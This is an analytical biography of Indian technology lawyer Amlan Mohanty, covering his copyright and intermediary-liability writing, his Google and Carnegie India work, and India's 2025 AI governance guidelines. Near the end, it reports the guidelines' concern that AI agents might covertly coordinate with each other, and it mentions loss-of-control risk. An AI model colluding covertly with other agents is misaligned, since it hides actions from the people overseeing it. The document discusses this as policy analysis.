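# Amlan Mohanty: Career in Indian Technology Law and AI Policy

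## From law school to Google's policy team

Amlan Mohanty is an Indian technology lawyer who leads policy and external affairs in India for Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026) reported his appointment on 10 April 2026. He worked on public policy at Google from 2018 to 2022, then researched AI regulation at Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and sat on the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. Carnegie Endowment's *Amlan Mohanty*, his profile at the think tank, now carries a notice that he has left, but Centre for Responsible AI's *Amlan Mohanty*, a profile on a website of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, still lists him at Carnegie.

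In the table below, "documented" means a source states the date or was written at the time. "Uncertain" means the role is on record but its dates are inferred or come from one weak source.

| Role | Dates | Status of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Student, National Law School of India University (NLSIU) | Graduated by November 2014 | Uncertain: no years of entry or graduation |
| Contributor, SpicyIP (a blog) | About 2010 to at least late 2012 | 2012 documented; 2010 uncertain |
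| Chief editor, *Indian Journal of Law and Technology* | 2012–2013 | Uncertain: one list gives the years |
| Lawyer, Trilegal | There in November 2014 | Documented for that month only |
| Founder, Techlawtopia (a website) | November 2014 | Documented |
| Public policy, Google | 2018–2022 | Documented, by year only |
| Independent consultant | After Google | Uncertain |
| Researcher, Carnegie India | Between 2022 and April 2026 | Uncertain |
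| Non-resident fellow, NITI Aayog | Before April 2026 | Uncertain |
| Associate research fellow, Centre for Responsible AI | Publications in 2025 and 2026 | Uncertain: no start or end date |
| Member, AI guidelines committee | Guidelines came out in 2025 | Documented for publication only |
| Visiting professor, NLSIU | There in April 2026 | Start uncertain |
| Head of India policy, Anthropic | From April 2026 | Documented |

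The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is India's lead ministry for technology regulation. It writes the rules that online services have to follow, and the AI guidelines committee belonged to it. NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank, which advises but cannot make binding rules.

The other term is intermediary liability, the rules on when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post. The starting point in India is section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, which shields an "intermediary" (such as a web host, search engine or social network) from liability for users' material if it exercises due diligence and takes down unlawful material once it knows about it. Whether a service is protected therefore depends mostly on what counts as diligence and knowledge. Mohanty was writing about those questions as a student.

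### NLSIU and SpicyIP

Mohanty took a combined arts and law degree, the BA LLB, at NLSIU in Bangalore. While there he was chief editor of the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology*, according to an earlier version of the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Amlan Mohanty*. The list of past editors in Wikipedia's *Indian Journal of Law and Technology* dates his editorship to 2012 to 2013. These dates fit everything else known about him, but no stronger source confirms them. The journal is a student-run annual, founded in 2005 and free to read. In a call for papers carried by SpicyIP (2013), its editors described it as the only Indian law journal devoted to law and technology. Its contributors had included Yochai Benkler and William Patry, both well known in American internet and copyright law.

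SpicyIP is a blog on Indian intellectual property law, and Mohanty's posts there are the best evidence of his views before he had clients or an employer. The earliest seem to date from about 2010, since they discuss events of that year, such as the release of the film *Inception*. Mohanty wrote then about whether Google infringes copyright when it stores copies of web pages, and disagreed with Joe Biden, then the US vice-president, for calling piracy theft. He also wrote a two-part piece on sections 79 and 81, prompted by *Viacom v. YouTube*, the American suit over clips that users had uploaded. Section 81 preserves the rights of copyright owners, and lawyers disagreed about whether this meant section 79 gave no protection against copyright claims.

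### Course packs and section 52

Most of Mohanty's posts in the autumn of 2012 were about photocopying. Oxford University Press, Cambridge University Press and Taylor & Francis had sued Delhi University and Rameshwari Photocopy Service, a small shop on its campus, over course packs, which are bound photocopies of assigned extracts. When a fellow blogger suggested that the university settle and buy licences from the publishers' copyright society, Mohanty declared his "wholehearted objection". That October the Delhi High Court issued an interim order stopping the packs, and he responded on SpicyIP (2012), arguing that they were legal for five reasons.

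His main argument rested on section 52 of the Copyright Act, which lists acts that do not infringe copyright, including reproduction in the course of instruction. He argued that photocopying is obviously reproduction, and that Indian law allowed it because the Indian exception for teaching, unlike the British one, did not explicitly exclude photocopying. He also argued that "instruction" had to include readings that a teacher prescribes for discussion in class, wherever the student copies or reads them. As a fallback, he cited the exception for fair dealing for private use, including research. He relied on a Canadian Supreme Court decision from earlier that year, which he read as treating classroom copies as private study.

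The main argument had a gap. The Act exempts reproduction "by a teacher or a pupil" in the course of instruction, words missing from Mohanty's version of the clause, and a copy shop is neither. Later in the post, however, he used the shop's licence agreement with the university to argue that the shop was only an extension of the university and its library. It had won the work through a tender, copied what the professors' reading lists required, could take no outside jobs, and charged 40 paise a page where nearby shops charged one or two rupees. Mohanty argued that this distinguished it from Kinko's, the American chain whose course packs US courts had treated as a commercial business.

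His argument about quantity was weaker. He wrote that most of the extracts were less than 10% of the book, a threshold he took from an American ruling, and that the smallest was 3.5%. One reader objected in the comments that American thresholds do not bind Indian courts. Mohanty replied that in a test case it helps to know how other courts have ruled, and that 10% was a "universal" threshold, persuasive though too strict for a developing country. The reader had the stronger argument. In *The Course Packs Dispute*, an Oxford primer on the case, Gangjee (2016) put the extracts at between 5% and 33.25% of the original books, so some of the packs would have failed a 10% test. An American appeals court also rejected the fixed 10% benchmark in 2014. Another reader pointed out that the Canadian court had sent its case back to the country's Copyright Board without settling the matter. Mohanty answered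 that he couldn't see the Board deciding any other way.

Still, the Indian courts reached the same conclusion as Mohanty on the central question, the meaning of "instruction". On 16 September 2016 Justice Rajiv Sahai Endlaw of the Delhi High Court dismissed the publishers' suit. He held that the exception for instruction covered the packs, whether the university or its contractor ran the photocopier. In December two judges of the same court, hearing the appeal, agreed that the exception extends to course packs. They set no percentage limit, which made the 10% threshold irrelevant, and held that a teacher may copy as much as the purpose of instruction justifies. They sent the case back for trial on whether these particular packs met that test, which was a question of fact. The publishers withdrew the suit in 2017, before any court had decided that question.

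### One rule for piracy and for criticism

A month after the course pack post, Mohanty returned to intermediary liability. *Copyright Enforcement v. Free Speech* (2012), published on SpicyIP, criticized the government's 2011 Intermediaries Guidelines, which spelled out the diligence that section 79 requires. Under Rule 3(4), a service had to take down unlawful material within 36 hours of learning about it. The rule applied to every kind of complaint, so a defamation claim from Nirmal Baba, a celebrity spiritual leader, and a copyright claim from the record label Saregama went through the same procedure with the same deadline.

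Mohanty thought this was a design error. Copyright owners had a fair case for quick removal, but the same speed was dangerous for complaints about "disparaging" or "grossly harmful" content, two of the vague terms on the rules' list of forbidden content, because it let people suppress criticism. He pointed to the United States, where the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a takedown procedure for copyright and section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives a separate immunity for other content.

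He cited Google's 2011 transparency report as evidence of abuse. "Government criticism" was the largest category of Indian removal requests in the report. This only partly supports his claim, because the report shows what officials wanted removed but not which legal provision they used, and the rules took effect only in April of that year. He also cited more direct evidence, a study of the rules' chilling effect on speech by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group.

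Mohanty wrote the post because the Indian Music Industry, the record labels' trade body, had applied to join a court case to defend the rules against a challenge by an advocate from Kerala. He told the labels they were endorsing censorship for the sake of a weak anti-piracy tool. He objected especially to the blocking of whole websites without notice or a hearing; the labels had relied on a Calcutta High Court order against 104 sites. He wanted the government to start again with clearer definitions, different duties for services of different size and function, a more flexible deadline, and a counter-notice procedure so that people could contest the removal of material they had posted. He ended by mentioning that he had bought 700 rupees' worth of digital music that afternoon.

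Much of this would have suited Google, which he named as one of the companies that had to comply and which hired him six years later. But he wrote it while still a student or shortly after, and the free speech argument for it doesn't depend on the companies' interests.

The courts later did part of what Mohanty had asked for. In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, decided on 24 March 2015, the Supreme Court struck down the Information Technology Act's ban on offensive messages. It also narrowed Rule 3(4), so that a service had to remove material only on a court order or a government notification, and no longer on a private complaint. In December 2016 the Delhi High Court held, in a case between MySpace and an Indian record label, that a specific notice from the owner was still enough to require removal in copyright cases. Piracy and objectionable speech now had different triggers for removal,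 which was roughly the separation Mohanty wanted, though it came from judges reading the old rules narrowly and not from the fresh start he had hoped for.

### Trilegal and Techlawtopia

By late 2014 Mohanty was working at Trilegal, one of India's large corporate law firms, and had started a website called Techlawtopia. Both facts come from a short, very admiring notice, also titled *Techlawtopia*, by a student at another Indian law school. Tech Law Forum @ NALSAR posted it on 13 November 2014, so the site launched that day or shortly before. The student described the site as a non-profit with blog posts, legal resources and primers on technology law. Mohanty has kept it going as his personal blog.

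Carnegie's earlier profile also credited him with helping the Indian government develop "landmark policies on digital privacy, content policy, and telecom". The Centre for Responsible AI said more modestly that he helped to "draft key policies". Neither named the policies or said when he did the work or for whom. He could plausibly have done it at Trilegal, since the firm says that Rahul Matthan, the partner who heads its technology practice, has assisted the government on policy initiatives. But nothing links Mohanty to a particular project, and the only sources for the claim are his biographies. The years between the 2014 notice and his move to Google are also undocumented, apart from Carnegie's remark that he worked at more than one firm.

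### Google, 2018 to 2022

Accounts differ on how senior Mohanty was at Google. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in its earlier profile that he "led" the company's Indian policy portfolio, and listed its subjects as privacy, competition, AI and content regulation. The Centre for Responsible AI wrote that he "managed" the portfolio, and left competition off its list. CIO Insider called him a public policy advisor, which sounds much more junior.

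These can all be true at once. A large company's policy team in a country divides its work by subject. A portfolio lead handles the company's dealings with government on certain subjects, while the country policy head runs the whole team. Archana Gulati, a former antitrust official, was Google's policy head in India for five months in 2022, and Sreenivasa Reddy held the job from September 2023, according to Inc42's *Google’s India Policy Head Sreenivasa Reddy Quits*. No source lists Mohanty in that role. His current Carnegie Endowment profile omits the word "portfolio" and describes him as leading "Google's public policy and government affairs in India across privacy, platforms and responsible AI", which could easily be mistaken for the top post. He was probably closer to a senior specialist with several subjects of his own, though Google has published nothing that would settle the question.

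On privacy, a government committee drafted a data protection law in 2018, and the government introduced a version in Parliament in 2019 but withdrew it in August 2022. On platforms, MeitY replaced the 2011 intermediary rules with stricter ones in February 2021, and by that July there was a public dispute over Twitter's failure to comply. The new rules still listed copyright infringement alongside obscene and harmful content, an approach Mohanty had criticised as a student. On competition, the Competition Commission of India issued two orders in October 2022 fining Google a total of more than 2,200 crore rupees (22 billion) for abusing its dominance in Android devices and over its Play Store policies. Mohanty may have left Google by then, as no source gives the month of his departure. There is no public record of what he argued inside the company, or to officials, in any of these disputes.

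Mohanty has also not publicly explained why he turned to AI. His personal page only lists it as a core interest, alongside privacy and platforms. If his biographers describe his Google portfolio correctly, he was already working on AI there, before his research at Carnegie India made it his main subject.

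## Research on AI regulation at Carnegie India

The Carnegie Endowment first listed Mohanty as a nonresident research fellow at Carnegie India, when he was also working as a lawyer and policy consultant in Bangalore. It later described him as a fellow "leading on AI policy in Bangalore". Both profiles are undated, as is the notice that he had left. The author notes under his old articles don't show when he held each position, because the Carnegie Endowment has rewritten them since he left.

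Mohanty's known Carnegie publications all date from 2024, though he may also have published there in 2025. In February, *India's AI Strategy* (Mohanty and Sahu 2024) discussed the trade-offs in the government's plans for AI. His co-author, Shatakratu Sahu, was a research analyst at the think tank. An essay on AI safety institutes followed in June, and a long paper on regulation, again with Sahu, in November.

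### The case for a safety institute

An AI safety institute is usually a state-backed body that tests AI models, researches their risks and advises the government. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (June 2024), Mohanty and his Carnegie India colleague Tejas Bharadwaj argued that India, which had no such institute at the time, should consider one.

They traced the idea to the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had briefed officials on the risks of "frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. At Bletchley, the companies taking part agreed to let outsiders test their latest models, and Britain set up an institute that could do the testing. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon had their own institutes, a spread that became known as the "Bletchley effect". At the next summit, in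 Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link these institutes in a network to share testing resources and findings. India supported the summit's ministerial statement but did not sign the statement of intent.

The national safety institutes differed in their powers and structure. The EU's AI Office, which serves as its safety institute, can use legal powers under the EU's AI Act. The British institute had tested five models by then but had no regulatory powers. The American institute was part of a standards agency, and Singapore had given the role to an existing university centre. Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought the network would succeed only if the institutes could produce compatible methods despite these differences.

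Mohanty and Bharadwaj gave three main reasons for an Indian institute. It would supply expertise for the safety work already planned under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. It would keep India involved in the international talks. Companies would probably support it, because a state that could test AI systems might have less need for burdensome regulation, and because shared testing methods would help firms sell abroad. They ended the short essay by asking the government to convene a discussion. They did not propose a budget or staff, or choose between the foreign models they had described.

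Their prediction about companies soon looked doubtful. Three months later Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, reported that Indian opinion was split. Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, had been talking to people in industry, government and civil society. Some wanted an institute that could speak for poorer countries and supply skills the government lacked. Others, including people in industry, expected another bureaucracy and wondered whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. The sceptics thought of safety institutes as rule-making bodies, which, as the June essay had shown, described the EU's office fairly but Britain's poorly.

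Chaudhuri tried to satisfy both camps. He suggested building the institute around a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, and leaving regulation to the ministries. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on farming, water or health, including visitors from countries such as Kenya and Nauru. He added that it need not be called an institute. The idea is attractive, but it is mostly a plan for developing useful AI. He wrote little about who would test AI systems for danger, although testing was central to the version Mohanty and Bharadwaj had described.

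### The institute India set up

By October 2024 others were also working on the design. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Jameela Sahiba (2024) of The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi, recommended a "hub and spoke" structure, with a small centre coordinating work at universities, companies and civil society groups. Mohanty was one of several people making the case, and there is no evidence that his essay prompted the government's decision.

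In December, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), did not answer his question. It covered India's place in international AI rankings and the progress of the IndiaAI Mission at length, but the only news it gave of the institute was a consultation about scope and structure.

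The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrongly dated the launch to March 2024, probably because the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission that month.

According to the Press Information Bureau, the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute on a hub-and-spoke model, with universities and private partners joining the hub and taking on projects. The Mission had already chosen eight projects. IIT Jodhpur was working on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model, and another college was working on bias in health care systems. Judging by their titles, the projects develop tools and methods, and none appears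 to test the leading companies' newest models, as the British institute does. The institute's structure is close to what Chaudhuri wanted, but its official tasks are closer to Mohanty's version. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which Mohanty helped to draft, listed those tasks as research, draft standards and safety testing.

It is hard to tell how much the institute does. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from February 2026, lists it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing and passes on a recommendation to give it "adequate resources". A month later, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already working. The institute may be short of money. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and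 Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report, gives the Mission's five-year budget. Safe and trusted AI, the part of the Mission that contains the institute, gets 20.46 crore rupees (about 205 million) out of 10,371.92 crore, or 0.2%, while computing capacity gets 44%. The total matches the sum that the cabinet approved in March 2024, before the institute existed, so the government may have found more money for the institute since.

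### Seventeen interviews

Mohanty's main work at the think tank is *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper published on 21 November 2024. It examines what people in India thought about regulating AI and what the government should do next. The government's position had been confusing. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law, while MeitY was publishing plans for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI. In March 2024 the government told companies to get permission before releasing certain models, then replaced the order after heavy criticism.

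Mohanty and Sahu drew on months of public and private discussions and on seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found broad agreement that India didn't need a comprehensive AI law for now, that existing law could deal with many of the risks, and that some high-risk uses would need additional rules. Participants disagreed about how new the risks were and whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves.

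Anonymity helped the interviewees speak candidly. One official said the March 2024 order had come from another agency and was not MeitY's idea, which nobody in government was likely to say on the record. But readers can't check the claim, and an official might well want to blame someone else for an embarrassing order. Readers also can't tell how many of the seventeen interviewees came from each group, or which companies the executives worked for. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some people close to the policy held these views and made these arguments, but they give only a weak indication of how common the views and arguments were.

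Mohanty and Sahu gave no numbers to support their finding of broad agreement, so it rests on their judgement. They reported that none of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone AI law, but they also described a camp of lawyers who thought India needed one and officials who wanted more regulation. The debate has continued since. The government repeated in *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) that it saw no need for a general AI law at this stage. A parliamentary committee, however, recommended exploring a comprehensive law against misuse, according to Toppo's *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (2026).

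### From thirteen risks to five

Mohanty and Sahu held that a government should regulate only for a stated reason, normally a market failure such as harm to consumers or customers' lack of information about what they are buying. They criticized the government for often failing to give such a reason. For example, the IT minister had proposed intervening in contracts between creators and publishers without making clear why the state needed to.

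They then listed thirteen risks:

- harmful content, privacy violations, cyberattacks and threats to national security
- discrimination, unsafe or falsely advertised products, and breaches of intellectual property
- market concentration, global inequality, job losses and environmental damage
- loss of control, and superintelligence

From these thirteen risks, they picked five categories they considered most relevant to regulators: malicious uses, algorithmic discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks (such as a bank system or hospital network depending on a few AI products) and loss of control. Deepfakes and cyberattacks fit easily under malicious uses, and market concentration under systemic risks. They left out job losses, global inequality, environmental damage and superintelligence.

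Mohanty and Sahu criticized earlier Indian reports, including one by NITI Aayog, for discussing AI risks without specifying them or supplying evidence. Their own list of five risk categories has some of the same weakness. They illustrated discrimination with an American lawsuit over hiring software, and loss of control with a Spanish police algorithm. They acknowledged this gap and asked the government to study the categories in India before relying on them.

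### The three-way test

For each risk, they proposed one of three responses. The government should add no regulation if there is no evidence of harm, existing law is enough, spending on something like retraining would work better, or the problem is not pressing. It should clarify or amend existing law if the law mostly works but how it applies to AI is unclear. It should consider new rules if there is a market failure or consumers lack protection they need.

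On this test, the law on **deepfakes** needs clarification. Someone who circulates a fake video of another person may already be committing several offences under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, including cheating by impersonation, transmitting obscene material and defamation. But the law is unclear about which companies are responsible. The Act recognizes "intermediaries" and "publishers", and a generative AI service may be neither. Unlike a video site, which hosts clips that other people made, an AI service produces the clip itself at a user's request. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the old definitions were "being stretched too thin". Mohanty and Sahu wanted the government to update the rules on intermediary liability, a subject Mohanty had written about as a student, to cover the developers and users of AI systems.

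Algorithmic discrimination is a harder case. Mohanty and Sahu named four laws that could apply to a biased recruitment tool, including those protecting disabled and transgender people, but they still counted discrimination among the problems that need new rules. They suggested a right to object to automated decisions, a right to compensation for the misuse of AI, and new transparency duties. Their reasoning is sound, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision can hardly use a law against discrimination. But their own test requires evidence of harm, and they had none from India, so applying it strictly would have delayed new rules on discrimination until someone collected that evidence.

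Mohanty and Sahu saw no pressing need "at this stage" for new regulation of superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence and may pursue goals that conflict with humanity's. Their priorities were common at Carnegie India. In December 2025, Chaudhuri contrasted American and Chinese discussions of superintelligence with an Indian approach rooted in adoption and public benefit, according to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025).

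Loss of control is one of the five priorities partly because Mohanty and Sahu used the term to mean AI systems that make decisions without enough human oversight. In the Spanish case, an algorithm rated a woman as safe and her husband then killed her. Such decisions don't involve superintelligence, and a government can require human review of them today.

But the two risks are hard to separate, because Mohanty and Sahu's definition of loss of control also covers the development of autonomous systems and threats to national security. An AI that its developers cannot reliably stop would fit that definition long before it surpassed people at everything. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how soon such systems arrive, but Mohanty and Sahu gave no forecast and named no warning sign that would show the problem had become pressing.

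More generally, the test works badly for a catastrophe that might happen only once. Mohanty and Sahu quoted a legal expert who said that regulation should be based on risk and not on harm, "because the harm has already occurred", but they then made evidence of harm the main ground for new rules. This works well enough for fraud or biased hiring, where early cases can guide the rules for later ones.

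### Self-regulation first

Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least six to twelve months. Companies would make voluntary commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies would write codes for different sectors. Meanwhile, officials would learn how the technology worked and look for gaps in existing law. The period may have come from one of their interviewees, who had suggested spending six to twelve months looking for such gaps.

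One reason was cost, since new rules would mean compliance work, litigation and more work for a state that, according to their interviewees, lacked technical expertise and enforced its existing rules inconsistently. There was no estimate for India, so they used a European one of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for complying with the EU's AI Act, and conceded that this was a small fraction of the EU's economy. Their evidence for the benefits of AI came partly from a report commissioned by Google, Mohanty's former employer. They acknowledged that delaying regulation also leads to lost rights and freedoms, which are difficult to quantify.

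The other reason was that they expected companies to have some incentive to behave. A firm that wants government contracts has to look responsible, and a startup can use voluntary commitments to show that it is serious. The argument about contracts is reasonable for companies that sell to the government, but it doesn't apply to companies that sell to ordinary consumers. The argument about startups is weaker. An interviewee called these commitments "low-effort promises", and when a promise is easy to make, customers can learn little from it about which companies will keep it. Another expert similarly said that self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad ones.

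Other sceptics doubted the whole idea. One said that people who stand to profit from AI cannot be the ones to decide its future, and some officials thought certain risks needed binding rules. Even some executives had doubts, citing an earlier industry attempt at generative AI guidelines that had failed because it was too broad and prescriptive.

Many of the experts preferred co-regulation, in which the government develops, recognizes or endorses standards that industry helps to write and apply. They thought India needed it urgently and that it might be the best way to handle high-risk uses. Mohanty and Sahu opposed it until it had been shown to work in other fields. They argued that Indian officials were reluctant to give up authority and that few people understood how the model differed from self-regulation. They also argued that the industry bodies involved were badly run, lacked independent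 funding and were prone to conflicts of interest. They cited online gaming, where the government had turned down several industry proposals and left the field without working rules.

The gaming case shows that co-regulation can stall, but it is less persuasive as an argument for self-regulation, because ending government supervision would not reduce an industry body's conflicts of interest. Mohanty and Sahu's own plan is also close to the co-regulation they rejected. They wanted MeitY to set baseline requirements and support voluntary codes of conduct, and their definition of co-regulation includes government endorsement of industry standards.

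Their better answer to the sceptics was that self-regulation should be temporary and that the government should have powers in reserve. They proposed legal provisions that would let it specify which companies the rules covered, create new rights for citizens, and impose duties such as testing, audits and human oversight. Sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would take the lead in their own fields. Parliament would probably have to pass or amend a law to grant these powers, so they were not arguing against AI legislation as such.

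A company has more reason to keep a voluntary promise if the government can quickly make it compulsory. The government would need that power during the voluntary period, but Mohanty and Sahu did not say whether the power or the voluntary commitments should come first. They also did not say who would decide that the government had enough evidence to act. That is a significant gap in India, where a few months earlier officials had ordered companies to seek permission for AI models and then had to back down. Because the power to impose new duties would again depend on evidence of market failure, it would not obviously help with a danger that had yet to cause any harm.

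## Advising government and drafting India's AI guidelines

Mohanty held three other posts while doing research at Carnegie India. On his personal page, he describes himself as a nonresident fellow of NITI Aayog and of the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, and as a visiting professor at NLSIU, where he studied.

The NITI Aayog fellowship is the least documented of these roles. The clearest record of it is the membership list of the committee that wrote India's AI guidelines, which gives it as his affiliation. He may also have given advice that never became public. At NLSIU he teaches "AI Policy: Technology, Markets and Regulation" and an introductory course, "The Principles and Practice of Tech Policy".

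The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) credits Mohanty with a 2025 paper on self-regulation and two 2026 reports, *Governing AI Agents* and *AI Governance in South Asia*. The South Asia report was a collaboration with South Korea's National Information Society Agency. Mohanty worked on all three projects with Balaraman Ravindran, the IIT Madras professor who chaired the guidelines committee.

### A broader idea of self-regulation

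For *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (April 2025), Mohanty again relied on anonymous interviews, this time with more than a dozen experts. He set five conditions for self-regulation: companies join voluntarily, the rules are flexible, courts cannot enforce them, breaking them brings no civil or criminal penalty, and government and civil society take part alongside industry.

This definition is broader than the one in his 2024 Carnegie paper, in which Mohanty and Sahu classed risk management frameworks as co-regulation, which they opposed for the time being. In 2025 Mohanty counted the US government's risk management framework as self-regulation because no company has to follow it. Only this change of label removes the overlap between the 2024 plan and the co-regulation they opposed.

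His support for self-regulation had also grown. In 2024 he had treated it as a starting point, to last at least six to twelve months. He now wrote that it was a complete approach in its own right rather than "a precursor to binding rules", although he still expected it to produce evidence for later regulation.

Mohanty suggested making voluntary commitments a condition of receiving public contracts or IndiaAI Mission funding. This would give companies a reason to sign up, but for a firm that depends on government contracts, it would come close to compulsion, which his own definition of voluntary commitments rules out.

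### The drafting committee

In 2023 the Indian government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and a subcommittee of that group drafted a report on AI governance. MeitY published the draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed a second committee, with Mohanty as a member, to review the submissions and write the final guidelines. The committee had to study Indian law and other countries' approaches, then recommend a framework that would encourage AI while reducing its risks, with practical advice for companies and regulators.

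Ravindran, who had also served on the subcommittee, was the chairman. Five of the other ten people were officials or staff of government programmes: Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY, Avinash Agarwal of the telecommunications department, and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI. The rest were:

- Mohanty and Debjani Ghosh, both listed under NITI Aayog
- Rahul Matthan, a partner at Trilegal, Mohanty's former law firm
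- Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry
- Kalika Bali, a specialist in language technology

The committee's list describes Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI, but the government's announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), identifies her by her post at Microsoft Research India. Nobody was listed as belonging to a consumer or civil liberties group.

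Mohanty seems to have done a large share of the writing. Krishnan (2025) called him "one of the lead authors" in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. CeRAI lists the guidelines among its advisory work under only two names, Ravindran's and Mohanty's. Neither source links him to a particular passage.

### Seven sutras and an action plan

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, three months before India hosted an international AI summit. The guidelines are not binding. A week after their release, Matthan (2025) explained in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that they were the committee's recommendations and that the government would decide which steps to take.

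The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

The third is the most contentious. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* prioritise responsible innovation over caution "all other things being equal". Read literally, this applies only when the options are otherwise equal, so it gives a regulator little help when a useful product is also risky.

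The committee proposed a permanent AI Governance Group to bring together ministries and regulators under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing AI Safety Institute would provide research and testing.

The action plan has three stages, without dates. In the short term, the government would set up these bodies, look for gaps in the law, work out who is liable for what, and get companies to adopt voluntary commitments. In the medium term, it would amend laws, publish common standards and start a national database of AI incidents. In the long term, it would introduce new laws to deal with emerging risks. The only deadline is tentative, as MeitY "may" publish a schedule for compliance with the voluntary accountability measures within nine to twelve months.

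On loss of control, the drafters went further than Mohanty's 2024 paper. They noted that AI agents might covertly coordinate with each other, and recommended requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors, especially for critical infrastructure. They suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for a person to check, such as those used in algorithmic trading. They did not say how capable an agent would have to be before stricter rules applied.

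### Comparison with the 2024 paper

The "AI value chain" in this table means the companies and people who develop, deploy and use an AI system.

| Subject | Mohanty and Sahu, 2024 | *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Not for now | Not needed at this stage | Matching |
| Existing statutes | Can deal with many of the risks | Can deal with many of the risks, if enforced | Matching |
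| Legal gap analysis | Comprehensive analysis needed | Comprehensive review urgently needed | Matching |
| Risk classification from Indian evidence | Five categories to study in India | The same five plus national security, and an incident database | Matching |
| Voluntary commitments | For at least six to twelve months | No time limit | Matching, but differing on duration |
| Liability along the AI value chain | Update the Information Technology Act | Amend the Act, and grade liability by function, risk and diligence | Matching, with more detail |
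| Coordination across ministries | By the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat | By a new group under the Principal Scientific Adviser | Differing |
| Legal power to impose new duties quickly | Create it in advance | No proposal | Absent |
| Rights to compensation and to object to automated decisions | Consider both | No proposal | Absent |

Some of the overlap is word for word. The paper had a table showing which Indian statutes apply to six harms, such as deepfake impersonation and biased hiring software. All six rows reappear in an annex to the guidelines, with the same statutes and a new row on securities trading. The annex also repeats the paper's mistake of calling the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act the "Prevention" of Children from Sexual Offences Act. The drafters cited Mohanty's work in five of their 51 endnotes, including the 2024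 paper once and the self-regulation paper twice.

The committee clearly used Mohanty's research, but that does not mean he persuaded it. Mohanty and Sahu had reported broad agreement on the central points, including support for self-regulation. The subcommittee had also prepared its draft before their paper came out, and that draft already recommended voluntary commitments, so the process was moving toward Mohanty's position when he joined it.

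His influence is more plausible on the details. The committee listed transparency reports, self-certification, changes to company policies and monitoring by competitors as ways to hold companies to their voluntary promises. He had recommended all four in April 2025. The committee also adopted some of his incentives, such as access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules, but it left out the strongest one, the condition on public contracts.

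The missing legal power matters most because the 2024 plan relied on it to press companies to keep their promises. The committee wrote only that regulators might turn some voluntary measures into requirements "as the industry matures", which they can do only where they already have the authority. Nothing on record explains the omission, though the committee may have rejected Mohanty's argument for the power, or he may have stopped making it.

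### Voluntary measures and their critics

When the guidelines came out, Mohanty defended their approach, telling DW that India's framework "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the EU's AI Act, and that this gave developers more freedom while still managing the risks. In the same article, Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity expert, objected that companies face no consequences for ignoring the guidelines and called for a dedicated AI law.

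Companies still have to obey the statutes in the guidelines' annex. Someone who uses AI to impersonate another person commits an offence whether or not they signed a voluntary code. Problems arise when no statute applies, or when the victim, such as a rejected job applicant, can't tell that AI was involved.

Shefali Malhotra (2025), a researcher at Digital Futures Lab in Goa, made the fullest criticism in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*. She argued that voluntary measures could work only under certain conditions, including a competitive market, independent audits and redress for people who are harmed. She doubted that India's market was competitive enough. A study by the Competition Commission of India had found a few large companies dominating several levels of the AI market, and customers who have no alternative can't punish a company for breaking its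 commitments. This is a serious problem for the committee, which relied heavily on reputation and pressure from competitors.

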